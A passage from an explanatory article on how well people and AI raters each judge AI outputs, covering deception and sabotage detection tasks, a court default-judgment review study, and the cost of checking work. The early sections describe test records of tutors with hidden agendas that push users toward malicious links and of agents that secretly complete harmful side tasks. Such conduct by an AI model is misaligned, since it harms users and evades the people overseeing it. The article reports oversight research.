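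People were more accurate than the AI only on chatbots with a hidden agenda, and only by one transcript out of 60. In these conversations, a seemingly helpful tutor tried to get the user to do something unsafe, such as click a suspicious link. The cases that people got right and the AI got wrong usually involved social tricks, such as steering the conversation toward getting a researcher's email address. The AI did better on technical threats.

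The sabotage task is the closest to reviewing an agent's long run. Each record shows an agent doing an ordinary job, such as organizing email or managing accounts, and in about two-thirds of them it also completed a harmful side task. People had to say whether the agent's behavior was suspicious. They were right 42.2% of the time, which is below 50% but, with only 64 records, is consistent with guessing. Someone who called every record suspicious would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than either the people or the AI.

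Xu and colleagues see an opportunity here because people and the AI disagreed about 60% of the records. A developer who always knew which to believe would be right about 80% of the time. But two coin flips would disagree half the time, and always picking the correct one would give 75% accuracy, so the disagreement alone doesn't show that people noticed things the AI missed. The researchers' reading of individual cases is better evidence. People tended to catch behavior that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage visible only by comparing each action with the instructions.

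### Confident and wrong

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Sending only those questions to people would have raised accuracy to about 78%, but the actual routing rules achieved almost none of that gain. They sent 93% to 99% of the questions to the AI, because its confidence gave too little indication of which answers were wrong.

A standard way to measure how well an AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is to pick one of each at random and check how often the right one has the higher confidence. In one mixed set of 191 questions, the best version of the AI's confidence ranked the right answer higher about 80% of the time. On the three deception tasks, no version did noticeably better than the 50% expected from guessing. Adjusting the scores can't fix that. If the answers an AI gives with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, a developer can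 relabel 90% as 60%, but the new scores still don't show which answers are wrong.

Routing by confidence worked better for checking facts. On the web-search questions, the closest match to the task Jain and colleagues studied, it raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. This is the same 1.6-point gain, but it amounts to only three questions out of 180. Perhaps an AI rater becomes less confident when it can't find a source, but not when it has overlooked a sabotaged payment.

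Two forms of help barely changed the overall result. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the AI was unsure, this raised individual raters' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly. When the AI was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

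In the other, the AI split each question into about nine parts, and people answered the parts it was unsure about. This raised the majority's accuracy on the long stories from 37.5% to 62.5%, but there were only 16 such questions, and the AI answered nearly all of the parts itself. On the deception tasks, all 17 final answers were wrong. In one case, a tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The AI split the case into ten questions about gardening, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

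### Fifty-five pages and ten minutes

The most encouraging recent result comes from debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, a ruling for the company that sued. Staff should first check that the company has filed the right evidence, but they have about four minutes per case, and the files average 55 pages.

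In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and another 10% asked for too much money. They then built an assistant, based on GPT-4.1, that assesses whether each legal requirement is met and cites the exact lines or tables it relied on.

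To test it, they gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half had the assistant. The last column shows how accurate a reviewer would have been by accepting everything.

| Requirement | Students | Assistant | Students with assistant | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is too old | 78% | 87% | 88% | 84% |
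| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

Students with the assistant were 5.3 points more accurate on average than students without it, and they spent a quarter less time on each requirement. They were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, which would mean that people still added some accuracy. But that lead averages only about one point and was not shown to be statistically significant.

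Accuracy is less informative here than the number of defects found, because most filings are fine. Accepting every filing would have scored about 94% on average, the same as the students with the assistant, but caught no defects. Based on the paper's figures, unaided students found about 67 of 89 defects, and students with the assistant about 75. The assistant also reduced false alarms, with wrong rejections on the date of last payment falling from roughly 42 to 23. But both groups missed three of the six cases with gaps in the record of who had owned the debt.

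The study favored the students in some ways. They had a checklist, which the court's staff don't, and more than twice as much time per case. But the staff have far more experience and may use the assistant differently. The answer key itself combines the verdicts of three law students per case, who agreed only moderately on some requirements.

This differs from the result for single sentences, where showing people the AI's verdict didn't help overall. One likely reason is that this assistant was right about 93% of the time, so deferring to it was usually correct. Another is that students who doubted it could click on a citation to read the line it referred to.

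### When checking costs more than doing it again

The court study also shows that checking has to be quick for an assistant to save much time. An unaided student took about 49 seconds per requirement, while a student checking the assistant's answers took about 37, or three-quarters as long. The assistant saved the most time when the student would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact. Worledge and colleagues suggest using such assistants mainly on tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they can produce it.

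The less often an AI succeeds, the faster checking its work must be to save time. Suppose a person needs h hours to do a task and c hours to check the AI's attempt, and the AI succeeds with probability p. If the person checks the attempt and redoes the task when it has failed, the expected time is c + (1 − p)h. This is less than h only if c is less than p × h. If the AI succeeds half the time, checking has to take less than half as long as doing the task. This assumes that the check catches every failure, so the real limit is stricter.

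People tend to skip checking when it is tedious. Xu and colleagues read through individual answers and found that the AI's suggestions helped when they made an answer quicker to verify, for example by pointing to one part of a long story. When a suggestion took a lot of work to verify, some people accepted it without checking and did worse than they would have alone. On the web-search questions where the AI was unsure, its suggestions lowered the majority's accuracy from 45% to 30%, though there were only 20 such questions.

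Human ratings also take a lot of time, even when they improve accuracy. In the best result from Jain and colleagues, people made about 1,800 judgments at about 15 an hour. Those roughly 120 hours of work produced about 70 more correct labels than the AI rater did by itself, or about an hour and three-quarters per additional correct label. That much work might be worth doing for an evaluation set that a developer will use for years, but hardly for millions of training examples.

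Repeating the work can also mean running the AI again, which is usually much cheaper than asking a person. The 50 runs per sentence were an example, and disagreement among them showed where people were needed. But repeated runs can't reveal an error that the AI makes every time.

### Length, checkability or expertise?

None of these three studies varies length alone. One uses only single sentences, another uses only court files of broadly similar size, and the nine sources in the third differ in subject, format and difficulty as well as length. Varying only length wouldn't be enough either, because an AI rater may also get worse as the work gets longer. If its accuracy fell faster than people's, people would be more useful on longer work.

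AI developers have a well-known measure of task length called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. The longest time horizon for any public model is 27 hours, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* for new tasks with checkable answers. That is about 160 times as long as the ten minutes the law students had for each case. Even if checking took only a tenth as long as doing the task, a reviewer would need nearly three hours, far longer than anything these experiments tested.

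The 27-hour figure is rough. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's trend and finds that different assumptions barely change the rate at which horizons double, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

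Task length is an uneven measure of difficulty, even for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A time horizon also measures how long work takes to do, which is not a direct measure of how long it takes to check.

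Length seems to be a weak predictor of how far people's accuracy falls below the AI's. The AI's lead on questions about long stories (19.5 points) was close to its average lead (19.0) and smaller than its lead on GPQA, whose questions are short. In the court study, students who reviewed files of about 55 pages without help were on average about four points less accurate than the assistant, a smaller gap than the crowd workers had on single sentences. But longer material is reliably more work to check, which makes people more tempted to skip checking.

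Expertise has more effect on when an AI rater overtakes people. The crowd workers got 44.3% on GPQA Diamond, and the AI got 68.2%. Specialists got 65% on the larger set of GPQA questions, so replacing the crowd workers with specialists might have closed most of the gap. The practice effect in fact-checking also suggests that expertise matters, since a few more hours of experience changed which kind of help was useful.

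Being able to check a claim seems to be the best guide to whether people can still add accuracy once the AI outperforms them. People added accuracy when they could compare a claim with a quoted passage or a line in a court file. So did the specialists in *DeepFact*, who became far more accurate once they could weigh an AI rater's evidence. This is a judgment across studies that differ in many other ways, and no experiment has compared the three factors under the same conditions.

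If a program can check the work, people may have little to add about whether it is correct, however long it is. However, the maintainers who reviewed patches found faults that the tests had missed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration in AI is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can verify the answers, and warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

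People still appear to be better than AI models at work that is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving: Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model was clearly below it a year earlier.

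These comparisons can't show that an AI has surpassed METR's staff, because the standard is the staff's own judgment. If a model designed a better test but the staff couldn't recognize that it was better, the model would get a low score.
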